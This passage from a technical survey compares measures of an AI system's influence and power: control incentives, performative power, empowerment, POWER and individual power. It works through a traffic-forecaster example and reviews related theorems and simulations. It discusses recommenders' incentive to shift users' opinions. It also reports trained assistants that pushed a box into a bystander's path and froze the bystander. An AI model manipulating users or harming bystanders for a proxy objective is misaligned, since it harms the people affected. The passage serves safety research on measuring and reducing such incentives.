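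Everitt and colleagues combine the two conditions in the *instrumental control incentive*. Let U be the agent's total utility and X the variable in question. U with the subscript X_d is the utility if X took the value it would have had under another decision d, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. An incentive on X exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

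E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages are conditional on what the agent has observed. Suppose the system shows apolitical posts. The left side is then the expected number of clicks on those same apolitical posts by a user whose opinions are what they would have been after political posts. If that differs from the actual expected number, changing opinions is a way of changing clicks.

The graphical test is much simpler. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to a utility node through X. For the recommender, the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one choice of functions that fits the diagram. The incentive is therefore impossible without such a path, but it may be absent even when there is one, for instance because opinions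 make no difference to clicks.

The test can guide a redesign. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Opinions then no longer lie on a path to the utility, but predicted clicks do, so the system still has a reason to choose posts the user likes. The fix fails if earlier posts had already changed the opinions of the users the prediction model learned from.

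Even a successful redesign doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same, because all the optimal policies might shift them as a side effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore defines a broader *impact incentive*, which covers influence on a variable whether that influence is a means to higher utility or a by-product. Carey and colleagues added this idea to their own paper in a 2025 revision.

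The theorem assumes that the agent makes one decision and follows an optimal policy, that the variables have finitely many values, and that the analyst knows which arrows exist. The single decision can be the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, so that assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. The arrows are easier to know than in most of science, because many follow from how designers built the agent and its objective. The optimality assumption is more doubtful, because a trained system may never discover a strategy that would serve its objective better. In that case the incentive exists but doesn't affect the system's behaviour.

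*MONA* (2025) applies the framework to sequences of decisions. It presents a training method that scores each action immediately, partly by an overseer's approval, instead of by its later results. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step onwards, while an agent trained with this method has a control incentive only on the current state and its immediate scores, because no path leads from the action through later states to its utility.

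*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses a relation called strategic reliance, in which one decision relies on another if changing the policy at the second can change which policies are optimal at the first. If a company's best forecast relies on how it sets road tolls, for example, an analyst can't examine the forecast alone.

An instrumental control incentive is either present or absent for a given objective and environment, so it doesn't measure how much influence a system has. Everitt and colleagues say that their graphical results can't compare the strength of different incentives. Suppose one recommender can barely change a user's opinions and another can turn a moderate into an extremist. If both earn money per click, they have the same diagram, so the analysis gives the same result for both. If the operator of the second recommender switches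 to a flat fee, the incentive disappears, but the recommender's performative power over opinions stays the same.

An analyst who knows the functions could calculate the gap between E[U_{X_d}] and E[U], but it would still be in units of the agent's utility. If radicalizing a user brought in a tenth of a cent, the gap would be a tenth of a cent, however much the user had changed.

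## One traffic forecaster scored by every measure

This section applies all of these measures to the same system, an example small enough to solve by hand. The calculations are this report's own.

Every morning, a forecaster recommends road A or road B to all the drivers in a town. Each driver follows the recommendation with probability e and otherwise takes road A. At present the forecaster always recommends road A, so everyone takes it. The distance between two outcomes for a driver is 1 if the driver takes different roads in them and 0 if not.

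Oberman similarly assumes that a person follows advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Oberman notes that this leaves out a driver who infers from the recommendation that there is traffic ahead and works out another route. The example also ignores congestion, so one driver's choice never affects another's.

### Deriving the scores

The action set contains two recommendations. Recommending road A again changes nothing, while recommending road B moves each driver with probability e. The larger of the two average distances is e, so performative power is e. The average causal effect of the switch on the share of drivers taking road B is also e. The two measures agree because every driver who moves goes from A to B, so no changes cancel out in the average.

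For the information measures, let q be the probability that the forecaster recommends road B. A driver then takes road B with probability qe. Write H(x) for the entropy of an event with probability x. The mutual information between recommendation and road is

I = H(qe) − q × H(e).

The second term is multiplied by q because drivers are unpredictable only when the forecaster recommends road B. With e = 0.1 and a fifty-fifty mix of recommendations, I = 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.052 bits. This is both the information flow and the strength of the arrow from recommendation to road, since the graph has no other variables or arrows.

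Empowerment uses the value of q that makes I largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

E = log₂(1 + e × (1 − e)^((1 − e)/e)).

For e = 0.1 this is log₂(1 + 0.1 × 0.9⁹), or 0.055 bits, and in the best mix the forecaster recommends road B on about 37% of mornings. That share is below half because recommending road B has the less reliable result. For e = 1 the best mix is fifty-fifty and gives 1 bit.

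For POWER, give each road an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which the forecaster collects each morning from the road that one particular driver takes. Recommending A yields R_A, and recommending B yields (1 − e)R_A + eR_B on average. The better of the two is R_A plus e times the amount, if any, by which R_B exceeds R_A. That excess averages 1/6, so

POWER = 1/2 + e/6.

This is 1/2 when e = 0 and 2/3 when e = 1, which are the values Turner and colleagues give for the expected maximum of one uniform draw and of two.

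| Measure | e = 0.1 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Performative power | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average causal effect on the share taking road B | 0.1 | 1 |
| POWER over one driver's road | 0.517 | 0.667 |
| Information flow to one driver, fifty-fifty mix | 0.052 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over one driver | 0.055 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over the total of 100 drivers | 0.9998 bits | 1 bit |

The instrumental control incentive has no row because the example gives the forecaster no objective.

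For a single driver, every measure rises with e. Performative power rises tenfold and empowerment about eighteenfold. POWER rises by less than a third, because a forecaster that nobody obeys already has a POWER of 1/2. Subtracting that 1/2, as in the earlier correction for luck, leaves e/6, which also rises tenfold.

All the scores depend on recording which road people take. If the data recorded only whether drivers arrived at work, and both roads led there, performative power and empowerment would be zero for any e. The same problem arises in Oberman's example with only one state of the world. A measure of changes in the state alone would assign the adviser zero influence even if it dictated the person's every action, so Oberman measures the action and the next state together.

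The two columns could also describe the same town at different dates. In Oberman's model, the probability of obeying can rise each time the adviser sends a message that builds reliance. If each message closes 5% of the remaining gap to full obedience and the gains don't fade between messages, 43 messages raise e from 0.1 to 0.9. Performative power calculated on the first morning is still 0.1, because the action set contains only single recommendations, not a series of 43.

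### Why the total for 100 drivers hides the difference

Empowerment, in the last row of the table, barely changes while performative power rises tenfold. Suppose the forecaster's sensor counts the cars on road B. When the forecaster recommends road A, the count is always zero. When it recommends road B and e = 0.1, the count averages ten, and the chance that it is zero is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about one in 38,000. A single car on road B reveals that the forecaster recommended road B. With only two recommendations, empowerment can't exceed 1 bit, and it is already close to that limit at e = 0.1. Raising e to 1 puts 90 more cars on road B, but they add almost no information.

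Empowerment over the total therefore depends heavily on the size of the town. With e = 0.1, empowerment is 0.055 bits for one driver, 0.45 for ten and 0.98 for fifty, while performative power is 0.1 in every case. In a town of 10,000 drivers, a forecaster that moves one driver in a thousand has an empowerment of 0.9996 bits.

The same thing happens when influence is measured by total variation distance instead of in bits. For one driver, the distance is e, in line with Oberman's result that the adviser's one-step influence equals the rate of compliance when the advice differs from the default. For the count of 100 drivers, it is 0.99997 at e = 0.1 and 1 at e = 1. The Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the size of the difference, rises from 10 cars to 100 over the same range.

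The choice of rewards determines how sensitive POWER is to e. If the reward is the average over drivers of the reward for each one's road, POWER is again 1/2 + e/6. If each possible count of cars instead has its own independent uniform reward, recommending road B with e = 0.1 gives a weighted average of many unrelated rewards, which is usually close to 1/2. The forecaster can choose between that and the reward for an empty road B, so POWER is about 0.629. At e = 1 it is 0.667. Under these rewards, 10 cars and 100 cars are just different outcomes, and POWER is almost as insensitive to e as empowerment is.

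A less precise sensor restores much of the difference. Suppose the sensor also counts cars that are only passing through, and their daily number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. Ten extra cars are then hard to detect, and empowerment is about 0.007 bits at e = 0.1 and 0.49 bits at e = 1.

A larger action set also raises empowerment. If the forecaster can send each driver a separate recommendation and observe each driver's road, the 100 drivers are 100 separate channels, and their capacities add up. Empowerment is then 5.5 bits at e = 0.1 and 100 bits at e = 1. Performative power is still 0.1 and 1, because recommending road B to everyone already moved the most people. By contrast, personalization did increase performative power in strategic classification, where one rule couldn't move everyone.

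### Four disagreements and what removes them

Suppose the forecaster recommends road A every day for years. The strength of the arrow from recommendation to road is zero, because a recommendation that never varies carries no information. Performative power is still e, since road B remains in the action set, and empowerment doesn't change either. Changing the sensor or distance can't remove this difference between the measures. The investigator can remove it by limiting the action set to recommendations actually in use, which makes performative power zero too, or by calculating the arrow's strength as if the forecaster recommended each road some of the time.

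Janzing and colleagues assume that a causal model specifies what happens for settings of a cause that never occur, but they point out that nobody can learn this from observational data, even with the correct graph. The forecaster has recommended road A for years, so the town's records contain no information about e. Anyone who wants to know the forecaster's performative power has to run an experiment or make an assumption.

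The measures also disagree when a new forecast makes half of the drivers swap roads with the other half, as in an earlier example. Performative power is 1, but the number of cars on each road is unchanged, so the average causal effect and empowerment over the total are both zero. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes the same ambiguity in A/B tests, which show users one of two versions of a product at random. If half of the users click under either version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of them start clicking and the other half stop.

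This disagreement disappears if the sensor records each driver's road, because the two forecasts are then perfectly distinguishable and empowerment is 1 bit. An investigator can instead reduce performative power to zero by using the traffic on each road as the data, or by measuring distance in minutes when both roads take equally long. The right choice depends on the purpose. A highway engineer can ignore the swap, but it may matter to a driver who has to pass a different school every morning.

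Fine control over something trivial produces the opposite pattern, with high empowerment and low performative power. Suppose an app has 1,024 settings, each of which lengthens a commute by a different amount between zero and 0.01 minutes. If the sensor can tell them all apart, empowerment is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Performative power is only 0.01 minutes, or 0.6 seconds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this kind of gap can be arbitrarily large when an agent controls details that are irrelevant to all the goals under consideration.

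With a realistic sensor, the app's empowerment is small, like its performative power. Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can sense, as Salge and colleagues stress, and a clock that shows whole minutes will usually give the same reading for all 1,024 settings. If commutes also vary from day to day by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one minute, even a perfect clock gives the app less than 0.00002 bits of empowerment. Performative power would instead become large, reaching 1, if the distance function counted any change as 1. Removing settings does not make empowerment negligible, because two distinguishable settings still give 1 bit, however small their effects.

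In the last of these four disagreements, the operator has no choice. Suppose a town gets its first traffic app, which can only ever recommend road B. The reference state is the town without the app, where everyone takes road A. Performative power is e, but empowerment is zero because the operator has only one possible action, so the outcome carries no information about which action it chose. POWER with independent uniform rewards is 1/2, the same as for a forecaster without influence.

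Only the action set or the reference state can be changed here. If the operator can also switch the app off, there are two actions, and empowerment over one driver is 0.055 bits at e = 0.1 and 1 bit at e = 1, as in the table. If the reference state is instead the town with the app, performative power is zero. The disagreement can't arise in the measurement that Hardt and colleagues propose for recommender systems, because their action set consists of the current scoring rule and small changes to it. It always arises when an investigator uses performative power to assess one past update and includes only that update in the action set.

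### When the outcome is a coin toss

The most awkward case concerns the definition of performative power itself. Suppose a driver takes each road half of the time, whichever road the app recommends. At least three kinds of driver would behave like this:

| How the driver chooses | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for the road and ignores the app | 0 |
| Looks at the app first, which delays the toss and so gives an independent result | 1/2 |
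| Tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the app or do the opposite | 1 |

The recommendation doesn't change how likely any of these drivers is to take either road. The formula for performative power still gives three different values, because it depends on the *joint law* of the potential outcomes, which is the probability of each combination of what a driver does under the current recommendation and what the same driver would do under the other. An experiment can measure how often drivers take road B under each recommendation, but not how often each combination occurs.

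Kallus makes the same point about harm with two independent fair coins. If one toss decides each person's outcome with a treatment and another decides it without, the average effect is zero, but the treatment changes a good outcome to a bad one for a quarter of people and a bad outcome to a good one for another quarter. These two groups make up the half in the table.

The separate distributions do set limits. If a share p₀ of drivers take road B under the current recommendation and p₁ would take it under the other one, the share who change roads lies between

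|p₁ − p₀| and min(p₀ + p₁, 2 − p₀ − p₁).

This follows from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which give the smallest and largest probability that two events both happen when only their separate probabilities are known. Kallus uses them to bound the share of people whom a change harms. If 5% of drivers take road B now and 15% would take it under the other recommendation, between 10% and 20% of drivers change roads. The average causal effect is 10 percentage points wherever the true share falls in that range. With coin-tossing drivers, 50% take road B under either recommendation, so the share who change roads could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

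A larger or better experiment doesn't narrow these bounds. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that randomization provides no information about the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. It adds that the true share equals one of the bounds only in extreme cases, so it will usually lie between them.

The forecaster in the main example avoids this problem because p₀ is zero. Both limits are then e, so its performative power is e whatever the joint law. Kallus proves a matching result for the share of people harmed. Data can determine that share only if, within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two options gives everyone the same outcome, and few real populations meet this condition.

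More roads make the limits wider. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) constructs joint distributions that reach these limits for outcomes with more than two values. Suppose that 50%, 30% and 20% of drivers take three roads now, and 30%, 30% and 40% would take them under a new forecast. At least 20% of drivers must change roads, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions, but all of them could.

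The disagreement disappears if the investigator uses each person's probabilities as the data, as Hardt and colleagues do for recommender systems. All three coin-tossing drivers have a distance of zero, because their probabilities stay at one half. Performative power is still 1 when drivers with fixed habits swap roads, since each driver's probability of taking road B goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Hardt and colleagues' distance adds up the changes in probability over all items, so it would give the main forecaster 0.2 and 2 unless the investigator halved it.

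A better sensor can help too, if it records what the driver's choice depends on. Someone who could see the coin could tell that one driver uses it to pick a road and another uses it to decide whether to obey. Changing the set of actions makes no difference, because the ambiguity affects every action that leaves people's behaviour partly random.

An investigator can't learn a person's probabilities from a single choice, and so has to watch the same people repeatedly or group similar people together. Kallus shows that grouping can tighten the bounds considerably. Suppose drivers from the north of a town take road B 95% of the time now and would take it 5% of the time under another forecast, while an equal number of drivers from the south do the reverse. Looking only at the town as a whole, the share of drivers who change roads could be anything from 0% to 100%. Treating north and south separately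 narrows this to between 90% and 100%.

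## Theorems and simulations that compare the measures

The forecaster example shows where the measures conflict in one small town. Some recent theorems cover classes of cases, including cases where the measures can't conflict.

### The set of possible futures

Oberman starts from the fact that POWER and empowerment both depend on the set of futures an agent can bring about. Oberman describes a future by its *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state taking each action. One position is at least as powerful as another if its set of futures includes the other's. When roadworks close one exit of a junction, for example, every future still open to a driver there was also open before, so the driver's power can't have risen.

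One set of achievable futures includes another exactly when its best value is at least as high under every utility function. Adding futures can't make the best one worse. Conversely, if one set contains a future that the other lacks, some utility function assigns that future a higher value than anything in the other set. The converse holds because the sets are convex, meaning that an agent can mix any two futures by tossing a coin. Tarsney's inclusion relation applies the same idea to lotteries over final outcomes.

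Taken literally, Oberman's order never ranks two different states. A future includes the present moment, so someone already at the beach has a possible future with more time there than anyone who still has to drive there. One solution is to leave out the present, as POWER does by subtracting R(s). Another is to compare the same state under two conditions, such as before and after the roadworks. Oberman's theorem does this by comparing a person's power in one state at different levels of compliance with advice.

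A score is *monotone* if it never falls when the set of futures grows. POWER and empowerment are monotone, and so is performative power, since adding an action can't lower it. If one set includes another, two monotone scores never rank them in opposite orders, although one score may be equal for both sets while the other differs. If neither set includes the other, the scores can rank them in opposite orders.

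Suppose an adviser can recommend that a client stay at home or travel to one of several towns. The client stays at home by default, including when they ignore the advice. For POWER, each place has an independent, uniformly distributed reward, and the client remains wherever they end up.

| | Eight towns, client complies 60% of the time | One of those towns, client always complies | All eight towns, client always complies |
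|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total variation distance from staying at home | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.8 | 1 | 3.17 |
| POWER | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Neither of the first two advisers can bring about everything that the other can. Empowerment and POWER are higher for the adviser with eight towns, but total variation is higher for the one with the obedient client. An adviser with both eight towns and an obedient client can bring about everything that either of them can, so every monotone score is at least as high for this adviser as for the others.

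These scores measure the size of the same set of futures in different ways. The total variation score is the distance from the default future to the furthest one. Empowerment is also a distance to the furthest future, but it starts from an observer's best single forecast and uses Kullback–Leibler divergence. POWER averages the value of the best future under each reward function. Performative power resembles the total variation score because it also measures the distance from a reference state to the furthest outcome.

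### An adviser's power over one person

Oberman uses this total variation score to define an adviser's power over a person:

Dev = sup_σ TV(f_σ, f₀).

Here σ is a strategy for sending messages, f_σ is the person's occupancy measure under that strategy, and f₀ is the occupancy measure without the adviser. TV is the total variation distance. The person follows their default policy whenever they don't follow the advice.

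Like the performative power that Hardt and colleagues define, Dev has a reference state and a supremum, but it differs in other ways.

| | Performative power | Oberman's measure |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Average over a population | One person |
| Reference state | Usually the current system | No adviser |
| Distance | Any metric on the data | Total variation |
| Operator's choice | One action at a fixed time | A strategy for a whole series of messages |
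| What it compares | Each person's potential outcomes | Probability distributions |

Dev can depend heavily on the time horizon. Suppose a client follows 5% of an adviser's messages. If the adviser recommends taking the bus every day, and today's bus ride has no effect on tomorrow, Dev is 0.05 over any horizon. If the adviser recommends selling the car every day, and the client can't buy another, the effects accumulate, and Dev is 0.34 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.84 for 0.99. Measured with the same distance, the performative power of one day's message over that day's behaviour is 0.05 in every case. To include the accumulated effect in performative power, an investigator has to put year-long message strategies in the action set and use data from the whole year.

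Comparing distributions also avoids the problem of the coin-tossing drivers, because Dev over their choice of road is zero for all three kinds.

Total variation doesn't reflect how far apart outcomes are, as Oberman acknowledges, but it limits the possible loss under every utility function with values between 0 and 1. If the adviser changes the distribution of the person's next action and state by at most κ at each step, the person's total value changes by at most κ/(1 − γ)². For κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that is 5 out of a possible 10. Wasserstein distance would reflect how far apart outcomes are, but it needs a metric on states, which Oberman's general model doesn't have.

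Oberman chose these definitions to satisfy four requirements:

- The measure needs no probability distribution over utility functions.
- It reflects control over outcomes and not luck.
- It is zero when messages have no effect, and equals the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
- It can express a person's loss as a difference in what they can attain by their own standards.

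Oberman judges that POWER fails the first two requirements. Empowerment, which ignores goals, meets those two but not the last. The inclusion order meets every requirement that an incomplete ranking can meet, but doesn't produce a number.

Performative power does about as well as empowerment on this list. It needs no distribution over utility functions, luck doesn't raise it, and it is zero if nobody reacts to the system. But it measures loss only if the investigator chooses a suitable distance, such as the money people spend to satisfy a lender.

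The requirements suit Oberman's question about one particular person, whereas Turner and colleagues wanted to compare positions for agents whose goals are unknown. Even Oberman needs two measures to meet all of them: Dev for the adviser, and the value a person can guarantee whatever the adviser says.

### From total variation to bits

If an operator has exactly two actions, total variation and empowerment limit each other. Let d be the total variation distance between the outcome distributions that the actions produce, and let E be the operator's empowerment over that outcome in bits. Then

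d²/(2 ln 2) ≤ E ≤ d.

The upper limit holds because the two distributions share 1 − d of their probability. We can therefore treat each outcome as the result of two draws, where the first picks a part of the distribution and the second picks an outcome from that part. With probability 1 − d, the outcome comes from the shared part, which is the same for both actions. With probability d, it comes from a part that only one of the actions can produce. Even an observer who knows which part the outcome came from learns nothing about the action in the first case and at most 1 bit in the second, so the outcome carries at most d bits on average.

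For the lower limit, suppose the operator uses each action half of the time. The average of the two outcome distributions is then at a total variation distance of d/2 from each of them. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions at a total variation distance of t have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 2t²/ln 2 bits, which is d²/(2 ln 2) when t = d/2. The mutual information between action and outcome is the average of the two distributions' divergences from their average, so it is at least d²/(2 ln 2) bits. E is the maximum of this mutual information over all mixtures of actions, so it is at least that large too.

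The limits are far apart when influence is weak. For d = 0.1, they are 0.0072 and 0.1 bits, and the actual value could fall anywhere between them.

| How a driver responds to "take road A" or "take road B" | d | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the named road 55% of the time and the other 45% | 0.1 | 0.0072 |
| Takes road A, except for following 10% of recommendations of road B | 0.1 | 0.055 |
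| Takes road C 90% of the time, and otherwise the named road | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each driver's behaviour shifts by the same amount, but empowerment over the last driver is about fourteen times as high as over the first. This is because the last driver rarely takes road A or B, but doing so always reveals the recommendation. The first driver's choice gives only weak evidence of it.

With more than two actions, the lower limit still holds if d is the largest distance between any two actions, because the operator can ignore the others. The upper limit no longer holds. In the example of eight towns with 60% compliance, no two recommendations are more than 0.6 apart, but empowerment is 1.8 bits.

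The limits can also apply to performative power. Suppose there are two actions, one of which is the current system and serves as the reference state. Each person's data are their probabilities, and d is the total variation distance between those probabilities under the two actions. Performative power P is then the average of d over the population, and the empowerment over each person, averaged over the population, lies between P²/(2 ln 2) and P. The lower limit holds because the average of d² is at least P².

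The connection does not hold for other choices of data, distance or actions, as the forecaster example showed. The limits can fail if the distance is measured in minutes, if the operator observes only the total for many drivers, if the data are random choices instead of probabilities, or if the operator has only one action and it differs from the reference state.

### Attaining goals and revealing them

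None of these distances depends on what people want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose *individual power*, which measures how reliably a person could attain each of a family of goals. For a state s and a goal g, C(s, g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. Then

individual power = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ.

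A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of individual power. The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, which together have four possible outcomes. With ζ = 1, both choices give 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the recommended value, the certain outcomes still give 1 bit but the coin tosses give zero.

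Individual power also depends on a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes. Suppose every option leads to a different goal, and a person is 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, individual power peaks at 2.4 bits when there are 19 options. At 100 options it falls to 1.5 bits, while empowerment rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits. Extra options can therefore lower individual power for people who make mistakes.

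Only individual power refers to goals, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect it to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the path of states that follows. This measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. If there are N equally likely goals, goal revelation can't exceed log₂ N bits.

They prove that

attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

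*Directed information* is the total, over all steps, of the information that the person's actions so far give about the next state. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over the person's possible behaviours. The last inequality follows because the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. If the person acts predictably once their goal is known, revelation and directed information are equal. Randomness in how the person pursues a goal can add directed information that reveals nothing about the goal.

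The *attainment floor* comes from an observer who guesses the person's goal from the outcome. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so the outcome must contain a good deal of information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result relating errors to uncertainty, turns this into a number. Let p be the largest error rate consistent with the person's individual power, which is 1 − 2^(individual power)/N. If p is no worse than random guessing, the floor is

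log₂ N − H(p) − p log₂(N − 1),

where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Otherwise the floor is zero. The proof assumes that the goals are equally likely and that no path satisfies two of them.

Suppose a person can aim for either of two towns and reaches the chosen one 80% of the time and the other 20%. All four quantities in the chain are then 0.28 bits. With ζ = 1, individual power is 0.68 bits, which is higher than empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that, if ζ = 1 and the goals are the individual outcomes, individual power is never below empowerment for a fully rational person making a single choice. Empowerment is an upper bound on the floor calculated from individual power, not on individual power itself.

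### Working switches and crossed wires

In general, none of the inequalities in the chain holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. A board next to the doors has seven switches that affect nothing the person wants. An assistant can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or make the doors work and disable the switches.

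If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each of three steps. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't enter any room. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits, but the person can reach every goal.

| | Switches work | Doors work |
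|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 2 bits |
| Probability of attaining each goal | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment would lock the doors. Adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, raising revelation to as much as 2 bits, but they would still be outside all four rooms.

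Revelation can also be misleading. Suppose a lift has a button for each of two floors. Each button works 90% of the time, and otherwise the lift doesn't move. A technician then crosses the wires, so each button leads to the wrong floor. Passengers who haven't noticed still press the button for the floor they want. An observer who watches where the lift goes learns 0.9 bits about the passenger's goal both before and after the change, but the probability of attaining that goal falls from 0.9 to zero, and the attainment floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

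Empowerment over the lift is also 0.9 bits before and after, if the passenger can only choose which button to press. The unchanged value has some justification, because a passenger who works out what has happened can press the other button and regain full control. Empowerment measures what someone could do if they understood the lift perfectly, whereas individual power depends on their actual understanding.

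Individual power is hard to measure from records, because it includes goals that a person may never have pursued. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore prove another lower limit on revelation, which needs only the share p of sessions in which people attain their goal and the share q that would attain it by chance. They calculate q by dividing the average number of goals that a session satisfies by the total number of goals. If all goals are equally likely, revelation is at least

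p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If an assistant's users have ten possible goals, attain their own 70% of the time and satisfy 1.5 goals per session on average, then p is 0.7, q is 0.15 and revelation is at least 1.1 bits. This lower bound is also positive when the assistant systematically prevents users from getting what they want, so an investigator has to check that p is above q. The investigator also needs a record of which goal each user was pursuing, which ordinary click logs don't contain.

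### Agreement in random environments

The switchboard and the lift are deliberately extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in a simulation of 50,000 random states, divided into 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses among eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to achieve their goal.

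The chain held in every state, as the theorem requires. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 was goal revelation, and the attainment floor averaged 0.274 bits. In a third of the states, at least two goals had the same best action, so no observer could have told those goals apart.

The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation to measure agreement between two scores. It is the share of pairs of states that the scores rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

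| Scores | Average rank correlation | Environments with the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and attainment floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and attainment floor | 0.58 | Not reported |

A correlation of 0.58 means that the scores rank about 79% of pairs the same way. In this simulation, the floor ranks states exactly as individual power does, so the last row also compares empowerment with individual power.

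Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement on the best state when they liken it to a coin flip, because two unrelated scores would pick the same one of 50 states only 2% of the time. The misses were also small. On average, the state with the highest floor had higher revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. Using one score in place of another here would often change which state is chosen, but would rarely lead to a bad choice.

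That conclusion may not extend far beyond the simulation, because the set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is a possible goal, so there are no useless switches to control, and there are no crossed wires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding either could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as environments grew. The correlation between empowerment and revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Each state also involves only one choice, so the simulation can't show how the scores diverge over longer horizons.

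### When helping one person hurts another

The comparisons so far have concerned one person at a time. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained software assistants in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, where a simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach a goal. The two could share a goal square and received separate rewards, so they weren't competing.

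The assistant didn't know either person's goal, and its only reward was an estimate of the user's empowerment. This estimate was the mutual information between the user's moves and later position, assuming the user moved at random, so it measured effective empowerment rather than the maximum.

In the main example, the user starts in a corner behind some boxes and the bystander is in a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push a box away from the user into the bystander's path and leave it there. The user gained empowerment and reward, while the bystander lost both. According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so increasingly often during training.

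Moving the goals and the keys needed to reach them produced 110 variations of the hallway layout. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block it with a box.

These numbers don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers designed the layout with a bottleneck. For a 2026 revision, they generated 400 random layouts and compared the trained assistant with one acting at random. The bystander was worse off with the trained assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the set-up. When the assistant instead tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, the range was 49% to 96%. Assistants that don't maximize empowerment can therefore harm bystanders too, and ignoring the bystander seems to matter more than which measure of the user's power the assistant maximizes.

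Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. However, the user received significantly less reward than before.

Performative power can miss this kind of harm in two ways. If the population contains only the assistant's users, the bystander isn't counted. If it contains both people, the average doesn't show who gained and who lost. Suppose the data are the number of squares each person can reach, and the assistant raises the user's number from 4 to 20 while lowering the bystander's from 20 to 4. The average number of squares stays at 12, while performative power is 16 squares. Performative power would also be 16 if both people had gone from 4 squares to 20.

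A different way of combining people can give more weight to those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham (2026) define the power of a group as

−log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ × individual power of h),

where h stands for each person and ξ controls the aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have 1 bit of individual power each, and an assistant could raise one of them to 10 bits by reducing the other to zero. The average would rise from 1 to 5 bits. With ξ = 1, the group's power would fall slightly below its original value of zero, so an assistant maximizing it would leave both people as they were. With ξ = 3, taking one person's last bit is not worthwhile even if seven others go from 1 bit each to unlimited power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme.

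Their formula measures the power that people keep, so it can't replace a measure of how far an operator can move them. But an investigator can apply the same concern to performative power by calculating that power separately for users and bystanders, or for the tenth of the population that an action affects most. Hardt and colleagues mention, but don't develop, a possible extension of their definition to effects that differ between people.

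## Measurements on real users and on language-model agents

In small worlds, investigators can calculate every measure because they know all the probabilities. Elsewhere they have to collect data, and each measure needs different data.

| Measure | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Performative power | How people behave under the current system and under at least one alternative (a lower bound), or under every alternative (the exact value) |
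| Empowerment | The probability of each later observation after every action the agent could take |
| Effective empowerment | Logs of what the agent did and what followed |
| POWER | A model of the whole environment and a distribution over reward functions |
| Information flow, arrow strength | A causal graph, how often each cause occurs, and experiments or a way to adjust for common causes |
| Instrumental control incentive | A causal diagram that includes the agent's objective, but no behavioural data |

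Researchers have estimated performative power and effective empowerment for people using search engines and for software agents built on language models. Both are easier to estimate than POWER, because nobody has a model of the whole web from which to calculate it.

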